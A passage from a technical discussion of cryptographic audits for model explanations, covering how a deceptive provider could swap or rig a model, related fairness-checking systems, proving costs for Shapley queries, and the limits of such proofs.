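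Customers' proofs are essential because without them a provider could commit to a harmless model, explain it correctly and then use a different one. The digest in the oblivious audit doesn't prevent this, because it fixes a table of answers without proving which model produced them.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* lists related systems for checking fairness, none of which covers explanations: a proof that a provider trained a decision tree fairly, audits that reveal neither the data nor the model, and certificates based on the data a model receives in use. These systems need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe cryptographic audits as more intrusive than ordinary ones and not yet adopted.

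The total proving time would depend heavily on the number of queries. If each proof took a second, the 208,800 queries for one default explanation of a 20-feature model would take 58 hours. Conditional Shapley values from 1,000 real records would take about 17 minutes, and the auditor could reuse the same answers for every person whose score it wants to explain.

Even a perfect proof would not solve some of the earlier problems. A single committed model can contain one rule for realistic records and another for artificial ones, and every answer will have a valid proof. The provider would also have to commit to the background data or let the auditor draw it. A protected feature whose effects cancel out in every average would still have an attribution of zero, even if computed correctly.
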